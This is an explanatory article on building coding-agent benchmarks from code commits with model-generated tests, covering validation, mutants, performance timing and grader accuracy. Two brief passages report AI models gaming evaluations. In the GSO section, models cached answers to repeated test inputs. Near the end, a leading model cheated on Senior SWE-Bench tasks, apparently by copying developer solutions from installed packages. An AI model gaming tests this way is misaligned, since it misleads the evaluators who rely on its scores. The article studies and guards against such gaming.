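The last step is back-translation, in which a model writes a bug report from the finished commit. When Jain and colleagues gave the model only the code change, it often wrote a generic description that missed the point of the commit. They noticed that people who report bugs often include a failing example and an error message, so they gave the model similar evidence. Its prompt contains the commit message, the changes to code and tests, the test results from before and after the commit, and the checks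 that failed. They instruct the model to write a short report with an example, the actual result and the expected result, without mentioning the test files or revealing the fix.

### A generated test for `parse_price`

Suppose the developer of the shop library corrects the comma bug with the same one-line change as before, but adds no test, and nobody has filed an issue. The commit message is "Handle commas in prices". SWEGEN would show the message and the changed line to a model, which might write this test:

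```python
def test_price_with_comma():
    assert parse_price("1,250") == 1250
```

This is the same check that the developer wrote in the original example. It is fail-to-pass, so SWEGEN can use the commit.

Running each test on both versions also removes some bad tests. If the model had mistakenly written the test to check for the text "1250" instead of the number 1250, the test would fail on both versions and SWEGEN would discard it.

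A model then writes the task description from the change and the failing test. It might read, "`parse_price("1,250")` returns 1. It should return 1250." This description gives the agent an example to reproduce without identifying the line to change.

### How many tasks does this add?

The increase of more than 2.5 times comes from dropping both the issue requirement and the test requirement. SWEGEN can also use commits that have tests but no issue, so the figure doesn't show how much the generated tests contributed.

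The tasks also come from few projects. Jain and colleagues removed the projects that SWE-bench uses, to avoid training on them, which left 4,578 tasks from ten projects. Test generation gave them more commits from each project, but the difficulty of building old versions still limited the number of projects.

*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied similar ideas to far more projects. Its system, Scale-SWE, processed 6 million merged pull requests from 5,200 Python projects and produced 100,000 tasks, about one for every 60 pull requests. SWE-rebench V2, which required both a developer test and an issue, kept about one in 920. The test requirement explains only part of the difference, because SWE-rebench V2 started from a much broader set of projects.

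Scale-SWE divides the work among three agents. The first builds environments for at most ten pull requests per project. The system tries each remaining pull request in the environment built for the pull request with the nearest number, and drops it if the tests fail there. The second agent reads the pull request and writes tests, which it can run and revise. The third writes the task description from the pull request and the finished tests.

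The third agent needs the tests because they may call functions that don't exist in the old code. Zhao and colleagues tell the agent to describe any such function but leave out hints about how to write it. This should prevent unfair failures like the one in `pylint-4551`.

Generated tests also let a benchmark use kinds of change that developers rarely test. In one Scale-SWE task, the agent must move beets, a music organiser, from an old testing tool to a newer one. The developers' tests couldn't check this change to the project's settings, so the generated tests read the settings files. One of them fails if the word `tests_require` appears anywhere in `setup.py`, so an agent that removed the setting but left the word in a comment would fail.

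### Does useful training data mean fair tests?

Jain, Singh and colleagues collected their tasks mainly to train agents. In one experiment, models trained on 400 successful attempts at tasks with real GitHub issues solved 28.0% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Models trained on 400 successful attempts at SWEGEN's synthetic tasks solved 27.8%, or one task fewer.

This is good evidence that synthetic tasks are about as useful for training, at least with 400 examples. It is much weaker evidence on whether the generated tests are fair, because the final scores on SWE-bench Verified came from developers' tests. The generated tests helped the team choose training examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the tasks, and the team trained its models on the attempts that passed.

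An unfair test does little harm when it is used to select training examples, because if it rejects a correct solution, the team can use another example. Claude produced at least one passing attempt for 2,048 of the 4,578 training tasks. Some of the rest were probably too hard, and others may have had tests that no reasonable solution could pass, but the training results look the same either way. Comparing 400 successes from one group with 400 from another also hides how many correct attempts the tests rejected in each.

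A test that accepts an incomplete solution also matters less in training than in a benchmark. A model can still learn from the record of the attempt how to search a project, reproduce a bug and edit the right file, even if the final patch misses a case. In a benchmark, either kind of mistake makes the agent's score wrong.

### When the reference patch defines the right answer

The model that wrote the first test for `parse_price` might add a second one:

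```python
def test_price_with_other_comma():
    assert parse_price("12,50") == 1250
```

For the input "12,50", the old code returns 12 and the corrected code returns 1250, so a test that expects 1250 is also a fail-to-pass test. But many Europeans write twelve and a half as "12,50". The developer wanted to handle thousands separators and probably never considered this input. The 1250 is a side effect of removing every comma.

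A more careful agent might check that each comma has three digits after it and raise an error if it doesn't. The two tests would then give these results:

| Version of `parse_price` | "1,250" | "12,50" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old code | 1 | 12 | fails both |
| Reference patch | 1250 | 1250 | passes both |
| Raises an error for a misplaced comma | 1250 | error | fails the second |
| Removes only the first comma | 1250 | 1250 | passes both |

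The careful solution fails the tests, and the version that crashes on "1,250,000" passes them. Running the tests before and after the reference patch can't reveal either mistake.

A fair test has to pass for every correct solution. Validation checks only one, the reference patch, and this check is circular because the model wrote the test to match that patch.

Validation can also discard a good test. Suppose the developer had committed the faulty fix that removes only the first comma. A model might write a test checking that "1,250,000" gives 1250000, which would fail on the reference patch. SWEGEN would then discard that test and keep only tests that the faulty fix passes. This risk is probably greater for commits without tests, since there is less evidence that the developer's code works.

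SWE-bench validates developers' tests against the reference patch too, and some of those tests also depend on the developer's choices. But a developer usually knows what the user complained about or has seen the program fail. A model writing a test for a commit with no issue has only the commit message and the code to go by.

A model that writes tests from the full patch may also test edits that the bug fix doesn't need, such as a function's new name. Jain, Singh and colleagues found that reference patches often include such edits to style and structure. They built a tool that removes these edits one at a time while checking that the tests still pass, which helps them measure whether an agent found the right part of the code.

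Back-translation can make such a test fairer by putting its requirement in the task description. If the description includes the rule that "12,50" should give 1250, an agent knows what to do, but the task then measures whether the agent can follow an arbitrary instruction. Because the description and the test both come from the same patch, their agreement isn't evidence that either one matches what users needed.

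One of the generated bug reports published in R2E-Gym shows how a developer's solution can end up in the problem description. It concerns the `thumbnail()` method in Pillow, an image library, which makes small copies of pictures. The report begins by saying that `thumbnail()` calls `load()` before `draft()`, and it gives using `draft()` before loading as the expected behaviour. A user would probably have noticed only that thumbnails used too much memory. The report follows the instruction to describe the bug, but it also diagnoses the bug for the agent and nearly gives away the fix. An agent that saved memory in some other way would not have produced the expected behaviour described in the report.

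Descriptions can also leave out something the tests check. When several tests fail on the old code, SWEGEN tells the model to focus on the most informative one or a few that show the general problem. This keeps the description short, but the grader still runs the other tests. If one of them checks something separate, an agent could fail for the same reason as in `sympy-18199`, where the tests covered two issues the agent never saw.

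A model could avoid copying the patch by writing the test from the user's issue report. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection*, built a system that is given only the issue and the old code. Since nearly any broken test fails on the old code, a language model checks whether each test fails for the reason given in the issue. The system also writes several possible fixes and is more likely to choose tests that pass on them. On 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 63% of its chosen tests were fail-to-pass.

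Tests written this way can't copy the developer's accidental choices unless the model remembers them from training. But they are harder to get right, and they require an issue. Nobody wrote one for the comma fix in this example, so there is no description of the problem independent of the patch.

### Commits that make code faster

If a commit only speeds up a program, ordinary tests usually pass both before and after it, so a benchmark has to measure running time instead. Two benchmarks from 2025 do this, one with generated tests and the other with the projects' existing tests.

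*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to search project histories for commits that improve speed. A model then wrote performance tests, which are programs that use the affected code on realistic data, and the team ran them on the code before and after each commit. They kept a commit if several tests ran clearly faster after it and gave the same results as before. When the model saw only basic information, 32.5% of the commits passed this step. Adding details such as the affected files and linked discussions raised the share to 43.3%. After a manual review, 102 tasks from ten projects remained.

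In GSO, the agent receives one of the performance tests and has to make it run faster without changing the results or tuning the code to that test's inputs, so the benchmark doesn't need back-translation.

*SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 projects as SWE-bench. It kept the rule that a pull request must resolve an issue but dropped the rule that it must change tests. Of 102,241 pull requests, 19,797 (19.4%) passed this first filter. Jimenez and colleagues, who applied both rules in SWE-bench, had kept 12.2% of the pull requests from these projects. If the two teams otherwise filtered in the same way, about 37% of the pull requests linked to issues changed no test file. This estimate is rough because the teams collected their data at different times.

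SWE-Perf still needs tests to time. It ran each project's unit tests before and after the code change and looked for tests that passed both times, ran the changed code and took over 30% less time after the change. It ignored tests that the pull request had modified. This left 1,696 candidates. It then repeated each measurement 20 times to rule out chance, and only 140 candidates remained. Many of the first speedups were probably noise, since the average test takes only 0.28 seconds.

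| | GSO | SWE-Perf |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Any commit that a model identifies as an optimisation | Pull requests that resolve an issue |
| What it times | Generated programs with realistic data | The project's own unit tests |
| Finished tasks | 102 from ten projects | 140 from nine projects |
| Success | Correct results and at least 95% of the developer's speed | No pass mark; the score is the average time reliably saved |

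GSO can therefore include a speedup that no existing test would reveal, such as one that matters only for large files. SWE-Perf misses those speedups, but its tests don't rely on a model to predict how people use the software.

The two benchmarks also define success differently. For each test $i$, GSO divides the running time with the developer's commit, $T_h(i)$, by the time with the agent's patch, $T_a(i)$. It combines the results for $n$ tests with a harmonic mean:

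$$S = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} T_a(i)/T_h(i)}$$

The agent succeeds if $S$ is at least 0.95 and the results are correct. Shetty and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because it heavily penalises slowdowns. If one test runs 1,000 times faster and another runs ten times slower, the more common geometric mean gives a speedup of 10, while the harmonic mean gives about 0.2, which counts as a failure.

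In SWE-Perf, an agent can earn credit for a smaller improvement. Suppose a test's running time drops from 1 second to about 0.8. The grader reduces the old times by 1%, then 2%, and so on, until the new times are no longer significantly lower. The last reduction that passes is the agent's gain on that test, here a little under 20%. By this measure, the developers' patches gained an average of 10.85%. The best system in the 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working as an agent, gained 2.26%.

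GSO would give no credit for most improvements of that size. In its 2025 results, patches from Claude 4.0 kept the program's results correct in 70% of tasks but reached 95% of the developer's speed in fewer than 5% of them. An agent that usually achieves half the developer's speedup would look useful on SWE-Perf but score close to zero on GSO.

Generated performance tests can also accept patches they should reject. Some of GSO's early tests appeared to call a function repeatedly with the same input, so models stored the first answer and returned it each time. The team removed those hints and moved the repetition outside the test. In a published example, a test replaces words in thousands of lines of text but compares only the shape of the result and its first five lines, so a patch that damaged every later line would pass.

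The circularity is weaker for speed than for bug fixes. The old code already gives the right results, so a test can take its expected output from that code instead of the developer's patch. But both benchmarks still use the patch to select tests, keeping only those it made faster. An agent can get full credit for speeding up those tests in a different way, but it gets none for speeding up another part of the program, even if that would help users more.

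## How are generated tests checked, and how accurate are they?

Benchmark builders check a generated test by running it on code whose correct verdict they already know, such as the reference patch and the old code. Some also use mutants, which are deliberately broken versions of the code that should fail, and a fresh solution from an agent that hasn't seen the tests. SessionFarmer, which Lu and colleagues used to build CropChat, uses all four. Even so, in an audit of 30 tasks whose tests had needed revision, the final tests wrongly passed or failed about 30% of one model's solutions and 40% of another's.

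### Requirements from recorded conversations

SWEGEN works only from the finished commit. SessionFarmer also uses recorded conversations between developers and coding agents, which provide separate evidence of what the developers wanted.

A language model first groups the conversations and commits that belong to one goal. An agent called the Task Author then writes the task description as a list of separate requirements. Each requirement must come from something the developer requested or approved, and must cite the supporting messages. The Task Author uses the reference patch only to see which requested behaviours the developer finished. Reading the whole conversation matters because 87.6% of the tasks depend on something the developer said after the opening message.

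Lu and colleagues also built 56 tasks from a company's internal records and asked four of its engineers to review 28 of them. The engineers did not review the tests, but they accepted the task description in all 52 reviews that reached that step.

SessionFarmer writes new tests even for tasks where the developers had written some, because they weren't writing them for these descriptions.

### Three checks on every set of tests

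A second agent, the Test Author, can read the description, the old code and the reference patch. The tests it writes must meet three conditions:

1. They all pass on the reference patch in three separate runs, which helps to expose tests that fail at random.
2. At least one test of the requested change fails on the old code.
3. They reject every mutant, and the test that does so must cover the requirement that the mutant breaks.

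The first two are stricter versions of the check SWEGEN makes. For the third, the Task Author alters the reference patch to make up to five mutants, each breaking a single requirement. The Test Author never sees the altered code. If a mutant passes the tests, the Test Author learns only which requirement it breaks, what input triggers the fault and what goes wrong. This makes it harder to write a test that catches one altered line but misses the same mistake elsewhere.

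In one task, a server keeps a list of the internet addresses it will accept. The list can hold single addresses, ranges or both, and an empty list lets everyone in. The mutant treated the list as empty if it lacked either single addresses or ranges, so a server that listed only ranges let everyone in. The first set of tests tried only lists with both kinds of entry and missed the fault. The second set added a test in which the list holds only a range and a visitor connects from an address outside it.

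Such gaps were common. The first usable sets of tests missed 271 of 1,307 mutants (20.7%), and the Test Author had to revise them.

### A solver that has not seen the tests

Mutants can expose tests that accept incorrect code, but not tests that reject correct code. Suppose SessionFarmer built a task from the comma fix in the shop library, requiring `parse_price` to handle thousands separators. The first tests check that "1,250" and "12,50" both give 1250. A mutant that removes only the first comma passes both, so the Test Author adds a check for "1,250,000".

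The new tests meet all three conditions, but the check for "12,50" still unfairly fails a solution that raises an error for a misplaced comma. The mutant doesn't reveal this, because it handles "12,50" exactly as the reference patch does.

SessionFarmer therefore has an agent attempt the task with only the description and the old code. The Test Author reads the resulting patch and judges whether it meets the requirements. If the tests disagree with that judgment, the Test Author has up to six attempts to revise them. Each revision must agree with the judgment and pass the three earlier checks again. In this example, the agent would expose the unfair test if it wrote the careful version, which fails that test, but not if it simply removed every comma.

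SessionFarmer checks each task's tests against only one solver patch, which is a small sample of the ways to solve the task. The Test Author judges that patch after seeing how its own tests graded it, so the review isn't independent. GPT-5.6 Sol serves as Task Author, Test Author and solver, so it may misread a requirement the same way in all three roles. If the Test Author misjudges the patch, SessionFarmer requires the revised tests to give the same wrong result.

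*GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) contains 110 tasks built from projects that use Unreal Engine, a system for making games. To check the tests, Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task, and GPT-5.5 reviewed the result for tests that were too strict or too loose. Two game developers then reviewed every task by hand.

SessionFarmer dropped 33 of the 275 tasks that reached the testing stage. In 18 of those 33, the reference patch conflicted with the task description. A system that writes the description from the patch would probably miss such a conflict.

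Checks and the revisions they triggered used 69% of the recorded tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), and the solver stage alone used 42%. SessionFarmer used about 1.8 hours of machine time per finished task, including time spent on tasks it later dropped.

### Did revision make the verdicts more accurate?

Lu and colleagues audited 30 CropChat tasks whose tests had changed during this process. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra each attempted every task three times. GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, then labelled each patch as correct or incorrect. Lu and colleagues removed three uncertain cases per model and graded the remaining 87 patches from each with both the first and the final tests.

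The false-rejection rate, $r$, is the share of correct patches that the tests fail. The false-acceptance rate, $a$, is the share of incorrect patches that they pass. Balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{(1-r)+(1-a)}{2}$$

A grader that failed every patch would have a balanced accuracy of 50%, and so would one that passed every patch.

| Solver | Tests | False-rejection rate | False-acceptance rate | Balanced accuracy |
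|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | First | 68.0% | 8.1% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Final | 34.0% | 24.3% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | First | 80.9% | 12.5% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Final | 48.9% | 30.0% | 60.5% |

Balanced accuracy rose by 8.9 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Terra and 7.2 for GPT-5.5. Terra's final balanced accuracy is between the figures Lu and colleagues obtained for SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE. Engineers wrote DeepSWE's tests from scratch.

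Based on the percentages, Terra wrote 50 correct patches and 37 incorrect ones. The first tests rejected 34 of the correct patches and accepted 3 of the incorrect ones. The final tests rejected 17 correct patches and accepted 9 incorrect ones. The total number of wrong verdicts fell from 37 to 26 out of 87. For GPT-5.5, it fell from 43 to 35.

Revising the tests did little to change how often passing patches were correct. Among Terra's patches, 84% of those that passed the first tests were correct, compared with 79% of those that passed the final tests. For GPT-5.5, the share rose from 64% to 67%. Failing became a somewhat better sign that a patch was wrong, but 38% of Terra's patches that failed the final tests were correct, as were 45% of GPT-5.5's.

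The final tests also made the scores more accurate, partly because the two kinds of error offset each other. GPT-6 Astra labeled 57% of Terra's patches as correct. Terra scored 21.8% on the first tests and 48.3% on the final tests.

These results can't be read as error rates for all 242 tasks, because they come from tasks whose first tests had proved faulty. The 87 patches per model also come from only 30 tasks, and one unfair test can reject all three attempts at a task. A language model produced the labels, and it may make the same mistakes about a requirement as the related models that wrote the tests.

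The comparison probably also overstates how useful revision would be for a system like SWEGEN. Nine of the 30 first drafts failed the basic checks on the reference patch, the old code or repeat runs. SWEGEN would have discarded tests that failed on the reference patch, but here they count towards the high false-rejection rates before revision.

The remaining false rejections can still lower CropChat's scores. Every agent failed the same 63 of the 242 tasks on every attempt, and some of those tasks may have tests that reject correct solutions.

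### What mutants can and cannot reveal

Every final set of tests rejected all of its task's mutants, yet in the audit these tests accepted 24% of Terra's incorrect patches and 30% of GPT-5.5's. Rejecting the mutants was therefore weak evidence that the tests would catch agents' real mistakes. CropChat has at most five mutants per task and at most one per requirement, so the mutants leave out many possible mistakes.

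Mutants are better for detecting tests that run code without really checking it. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test writing, gives an example from paperless-ngx, a document management program. The mutant replaced a function that processes incoming email with a single line that returned zero. GPT-5.4's test ran the function on two messages that had already been handled, and checked that it returned zero and left both messages alone. The mutant passed because it did exactly that. It failed the reference tests, which used unread messages and messages due for deletion.

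How many gaps a builder finds in the tests depends on how the mutants are made. When Li and colleagues tested SWE-bench Verified, mutants written by a language model passed the developers' tests in 380 of the 500 tasks, compared with 50 for mutants made by fixed rules.

A perfect result can be equally misleading when the tests target the same errors used to check them. *TEA-Bench-BR* (2026), which tests whether agents can program a clinical specification, reports that its hidden tests caught all 1,955 mutants. The mutants contained typical errors that the tests were designed to catch, such as treating every month as 30 days long or using the wrong comparison at a cut-off score. *TEA-Bench-BR* acknowledges that the result does not show whether the tests would catch other kinds of bug. When the 144 tasks were regenerated with different random choices, the tests missed one of 1,969 mutants because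 no test date exposed its 30-day month.

One way to choose more useful mutants is to base them on the requirements instead of the code. *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu et al., 2026) did this for 100 large changes that developers had first described in written proposals. Some of its mutants leave out a whole section of a proposal, and others change a required value or the order of the program's steps. *LoLBench* started with the developers' tests and generated more wherever a mutant passed them. The new tests had to use the program's public functions, which makes them less likely to reject a solution because its internal design is different.

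Checking tests against mutants doesn't directly measure the risk that they reject correct solutions. Mutants are edited copies of the reference patch, so they usually keep its function names and its choices on details the task leaves open. A test that requires one of those names can accept the reference patch and reject every mutant, but it will also reject every correct solution that uses another name.

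### How good are agents' tests before anyone revises them?

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) asked agents to write complete sets of tests for 165 command-line programs. For each program, the agents received a detailed specification, typically about 5,600 words long, but no code. The paper measured the share of tests that passed on the original program and the share of mutants that those passing tests caught.

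| Model | Tests that pass on the original program | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% |

Most of the tests were valid, so a builder who checked them only against the original program would have little reason to worry. The agents also seem to have understood the specifications, since the two leading models passed about 92% of the reference tests when they wrote the programs themselves.

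Unclear specifications don't explain the missed mutants either. When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the original program, the validity of its tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of mutants they caught barely changed, from 37.7% to 38.1%. The agents mostly tested the main features and left out combinations of inputs. For instance, one program could search several files at once, but Sol's test used only one file, so it missed a mutant that ignored every file after the first.

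Opus's test missed another mutant because it checked too little. The program can generate a script that completes commands in Elvish, a command-line shell, but the mutant generated one for Zsh, another shell. Opus requested the Elvish script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands, which was also true of the Zsh script.

Using several models helped only a little. When Egashira and colleagues pooled the mutants from all the programs, Opus, Sol and Gemini together caught 59% of them, compared with 54% for Opus alone.

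These mutants are hard to catch because Egashira and colleagues designed each one to break a single requirement. A typical program has 679 reference tests, and 73% of the mutants fail exactly one. Agents' real mistakes may be broader and easier to catch, so tests that score 55.5% on these mutants may catch a larger share of agents' faulty programs. The task is also harder than writing tests for one commit. SessionFarmer's first tests caught 79% of their mutants, but its Test Author could read the reference patch and had a description averaging about 370 words.

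### Tests that fail to separate good patches from bad

In R2E-Gym, Jain and colleagues used generated tests to choose among an agent's solutions. The agent attempted each SWE-bench Verified task 26 times, and a second agent wrote tests from the issue without seeing the reference patch. After checking that patches hadn't broken older features, the researchers chose the one that passed the most generated tests.

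At least one of the agent's 26 attempts was correct on 64.4% of the tasks, so selecting patches with a perfect set of tests would have solved 64.4%. Selecting them with the generated tests solved 43.7%, compared with 34.4% for a single attempt without any selection. That is a gain of 9.3 percentage points out of a possible 30, or less than a third.

To find out why, Jain and colleagues measured how often a test separates correct patches from incorrect ones. Let $s(p,t)$ be 1 if patch $p$ passes test $t$ and 0 if it fails. With $G$ as the set of correct patches and $W$ as the set of incorrect ones, a test separates them if

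$$\max_{p \in W} s(p,t) \neq \max_{p \in G} s(p,t)$$

For most tasks, fewer than 20% of the generated tests both failed on the old code and passed on the reference patch. Many passed on the old code, so they didn't reproduce the bug. Many others failed on the reference patch, mostly because of errors in the tests.

The measure is strict. Suppose an agent writes one correct patch for the comma bug and ten incorrect ones, and a test for "1,250" rejects every incorrect patch except one that removes only the first comma. The test still counts as failing to separate correct patches from incorrect ones. The measure therefore understates how useful the tests are for eliminating bad patches, but it shows how easily one bad patch can tie with a good one.

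Jain and colleagues call a test "toxic" if at least one incorrect patch passes it and no correct patch does. Toxic tests were rare overall but made up as many as 10% of the tests for some tasks. Patches counted as correct if they passed the developers' tests, so some toxic tests may have been sound tests that caught an error the developers had missed.

A benchmark builder who runs the tests on the reference patch and the old code would remove many of those that Jain and colleagues found unhelpful. But a bad test that remains does more harm in a benchmark than it does when tests only rank an agent's solutions. In ranking, one unfair test lowers a good patch's score by a single point, whereas a benchmark usually requires a solution to pass every test. CropChat has about 12 tests per task. If each had a 3% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct solution, independently of the others, together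 they would reject about 31% of correct solutions.

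## Can tasks be built without tested commits or fixed tests?

Benchmark builders can create tasks without tested commits or without fixed tests, but each alternative lacks something that tested commits provide. They can break working code on purpose or ask engineers to invent tasks. Both methods still come with fixed tests, so every agent faces the same check. Builders can also write tests after seeing each solution, or have a language model judge a patch by reading it. These two methods can accommodate a design that nobody expected, but they may also give the same patch different verdicts.

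### Breaking code that works

*SWE-smith* (2025) produces training tasks from a tested project without historical fixes. It introduces a bug into code that passes its tests, then reruns the tests. If some now fail, the broken code becomes the starting point of a task. The failing tests serve as fail-to-pass tests, and the original code is the reference solution.

SWE-smith makes bugs in four ways. Suppose `parse_price` in the shop library now handles commas correctly, and a test checks that "1,250" gives 1250:

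| How SWE-smith makes the bug | Possible result in the shop library |
|---|---|
| A language model rewrites a function with a mistake | `parse_price` turns each comma into a decimal point |
| A program changes a function's structure by fixed rules | The call that removes commas disappears |
| It undoes a past pull request | `parse_price` again keeps only the text before the first comma |
| It combines several bugs | `parse_price` fails on commas, and a second function fails too |

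The test for "1,250" fails in every row, so all four bugs could become tasks. SWE-smith would discard a bug that affected only "1,250,000", because the existing test would still pass.

Undoing a pull request can turn even a fix that came without a test into a task. If one developer fixed the comma bug and another added the test a year later, SWE-bench could use neither change. SWE-smith could remove the fix from the current code so that the test fails, unless later edits had made the fix hard to remove.

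One working version of a project can supply many bugs, so the method also avoids much of the installation work that stopped many candidates in SWE-rebench V2. In a January 2026 post on the SWE-bench website, Kevin Li and Arpandeep Khatua announced an extension to JavaScript with 6,099 validated patches.

The code still needs tests, though, so untested functions and documentation can't supply tasks. A benchmark built this way would also have to hide the failing tests, because they are already in the project. The correct code is also public, so a model may have seen it in training.

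It is also unclear how closely planted bugs resemble the ones developers make. *SWE-at-Scale* tries to make them more realistic by training a model on real fixes in reverse, so it learns to turn correct code into faulty code. In a comparison of generated bugs, evaluators judged the bugs from its two versions more likely to occur in real development in 55.9% and 61.2% of cases, a modest advantage. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*, cite earlier work as evidence that synthetic issues train agents less well than real ones. Jain, Singh and colleagues found almost no difference in R2E-Gym, but their synthetic issues described real commits, not planted bugs.

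### Asking engineers to write the tasks and tests

DeepSWE, a benchmark that Huang, Lee and colleagues released in 2026, uses no historical changes. (Other researchers released a coding agent of the same name in 2025.) Software engineers invent a change to a real project, describe it and write tests based on the description rather than on a particular patch. A language model then audits the results. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts 113 such tasks across 91 repositories.

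No project has merged these changes, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the solutions. Tests based on the description should also include fewer requirements that an agent can't know about. These tests still misjudge some solutions. In an audit by Lu, Zeng and colleagues, who built CropChat, DeepSWE's verdicts matched a language model's labels for about 79% of 150 solutions.

Vrdoljak and colleagues built a similar benchmark of 100 tasks, which took a lot of work. An engineer who knows a project well drafts a request and a grading plan, which a reviewer must approve before the engineer builds anything. The engineer then writes a reference solution and a grader, and a senior engineer checks everything. Engineers may not base tasks on bugs that someone has already fixed in public. Thirty-nine engineers contributed, but the final 100 tasks came from only 17 of them.

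Most of the grading criteria are tests that use the program's public functions. Each criterion has a weight $w_i$ and a score $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. Some tasks also have gates, which are conditions such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, or blockers, which are essential requirements. If $\kappa$ is the highest score allowed when a blocker fails, an attempt earns

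$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if a gate fails} \\ \min\left(\sum_i w_i c_i,\ \kappa\right) & \text{if a blocker fails but no gate does} \\ \sum_i w_i c_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that earns 0.9 on the weighted criteria but fails a blocker with a limit of 0.6 scores 0.6. Because attempts can earn partial credit, the average score is not a resolved rate. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3%, but only 26.6% of its attempts earned full credit.

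The checks on the graders go further than SWE-bench's two test runs. The reference solution must score 1, while the untouched project and a version with only a new comment must score 0. For 35 tasks, the grader must also accept a different correct solution. For 30, it must reject a deliberate cheat, such as code that handles only the tested inputs.

The alternative solutions test directly for false rejections, but the other 65 tasks have no such check, and Vrdoljak and colleagues have not yet measured how often their graders disagree with an independent judge. On the hardest task, all seven models averaged between 2.3% and 2.7%. The task may be very difficult, but a faulty grader could produce the same scores.

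The benchmark is small because it takes so much expert work, so its scores depend heavily on which tasks it includes. The 95% intervals from repeated attempts at the same tasks were at most 1.9 points either side of a model's score. They widened to between 3.3 and 5.5 points when they allowed for a different choice of tasks. Vrdoljak and colleagues also selected tasks that were hard for current models, so the scores don't estimate how often an agent would succeed with ordinary requests.

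### Writing tests after the agent has finished

Writing tests for a new feature in advance usually requires knowing what its functions, files or settings will be called. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) avoids this by having an AI agent write some of the tests after seeing the solution.

The benchmark has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects, and half are private. Each task comes from a real pull request, or from several that together built one feature. The task descriptions read like messages between colleagues, and their median length is 31% of SWE-Bench Pro's.

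One task comes from Harbor, a program for running AI evaluations. A developer had extended Harbor so that an evaluation could have several steps, each with its own instruction and tests. His version recognises such an evaluation by a folder called `steps`, but the name `phases` would have worked just as well. A test that required `steps` would be unfair to an agent that had to choose the folder's name itself.

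Senior SWE-Bench grades a solution to this task as follows:

1. Tests that experts wrote in advance check that ordinary single-step evaluations still work.
2. A validation agent reads the patch and an expert's testing recipe, which the solving agent never sees. The recipe covers what to check, such as whether the steps run in order, but doesn't fix the names.
3. The validation agent writes test scripts to suit the patch. For an agent that chose `phases`, they would create a folder with that name.
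4. A language model reviews the scripts. It can ask for a revision, or discard the attempt if the tests are invalid or seem designed to help the patch pass.
5. The finished scripts run on several cases, with no language model involved.

Only feature tasks use the validation agent. The benchmark's other requirements can go beyond the request only if the existing code clearly depends on them or no reasonable alternative exists. For example, a test may require a limit on a page that could otherwise return 20 million items.

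To check each recipe, Snorkel AI runs the validation agent three times on the reference patch and three times on an empty one. It keeps the task only if the reference patch always passes and the empty one always fails. Three runs can easily miss an occasional error. If the validation agent wrongly failed the reference patch 10% of the time, the patch would still pass all three runs 73% of the time. The reference patch also tests the agent only on the developer's design, while the agent's main purpose is to handle other designs. Henry Ehrenberg, who leads the project, said the team also tests several reference solutions, but he gave no error rate.

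The team expected a strong coding agent to write suitable tests from a single prompt, but the agent made many different mistakes. Even after the experts improved the recipes, a helper script could still assume a particular web address or data format and reject a valid design. Snorkel AI discards fewer than 5% of attempts, and the validation agent typically adds 11% to the running time and 6% to the token cost. That is little overhead for letting agents choose their own design, if the verdicts are accurate.

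Adaptive tests don't stop an agent from finding the developer's code. Senior SWE-Bench blocks access to GitHub, but agents can install software packages and might unpack one to copy the solution. In *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, Ehrenberg (2026) reports that the team excluded 12 tasks from the leaderboard because a leading model had cheated on them. After the team moved to three attempts per task, it excluded only five, because an attempt without cheating could still count.

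### Judging a patch by reading it

Xu, Tan and colleagues wanted a grader that needs no tests, partly because few of the pull requests they examined had any. Their model, R4P, takes an issue and four candidate patches as input and lists the patches it classifies as correct. It doesn't run code, and its input doesn't include the tests or the reference patch.

Comparing patches can reveal a mistake that is easy to miss when reading only one. For example, if one patch to `parse_price` removes only the first comma and another removes them all, they treat numbers such as "1,250,000" differently. Models that judged one patch at a time accepted too many wrong ones.

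To train R4P, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write six patches for each of 2,438 issues and used the projects' tests to label them. For a group of $N$ patches, R4P's reward was the share it labelled correctly:

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

Here $y_i$ is the test result for patch $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is R4P's prediction. The team then tried R4P on 1,340 patches that four other agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Half of the patches had passed the tests, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. R4P predicted the test result correctly for 72.2% of the patches, and GPT-5, without this training, did so for 76.2%.

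These figures measure agreement with tests, not with people. When R4P and a test give different results, the test may be wrong. R4P was also trained on test results, so it may have learned some of their errors.

An accuracy of 72.2% is too low for comparing agents. If the verifier is wrong equally often on correct and incorrect patches, an agent that solves 70% of the tasks would score about 59% and one that solves 50% would score 50%, so the gap between them would shrink from 20 points to about 9.

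In one of its errors, R4P approved a faulty patch for a bug in Django's middleware, the components that process web requests. Django prepares a handler for each component before creating the component. If Django then skips that component, the prepared handler stays in place and can break the next component. The patch created the component before preparing the handler, but R4P approved it because it wrongly judged that the code did these steps in the right order.

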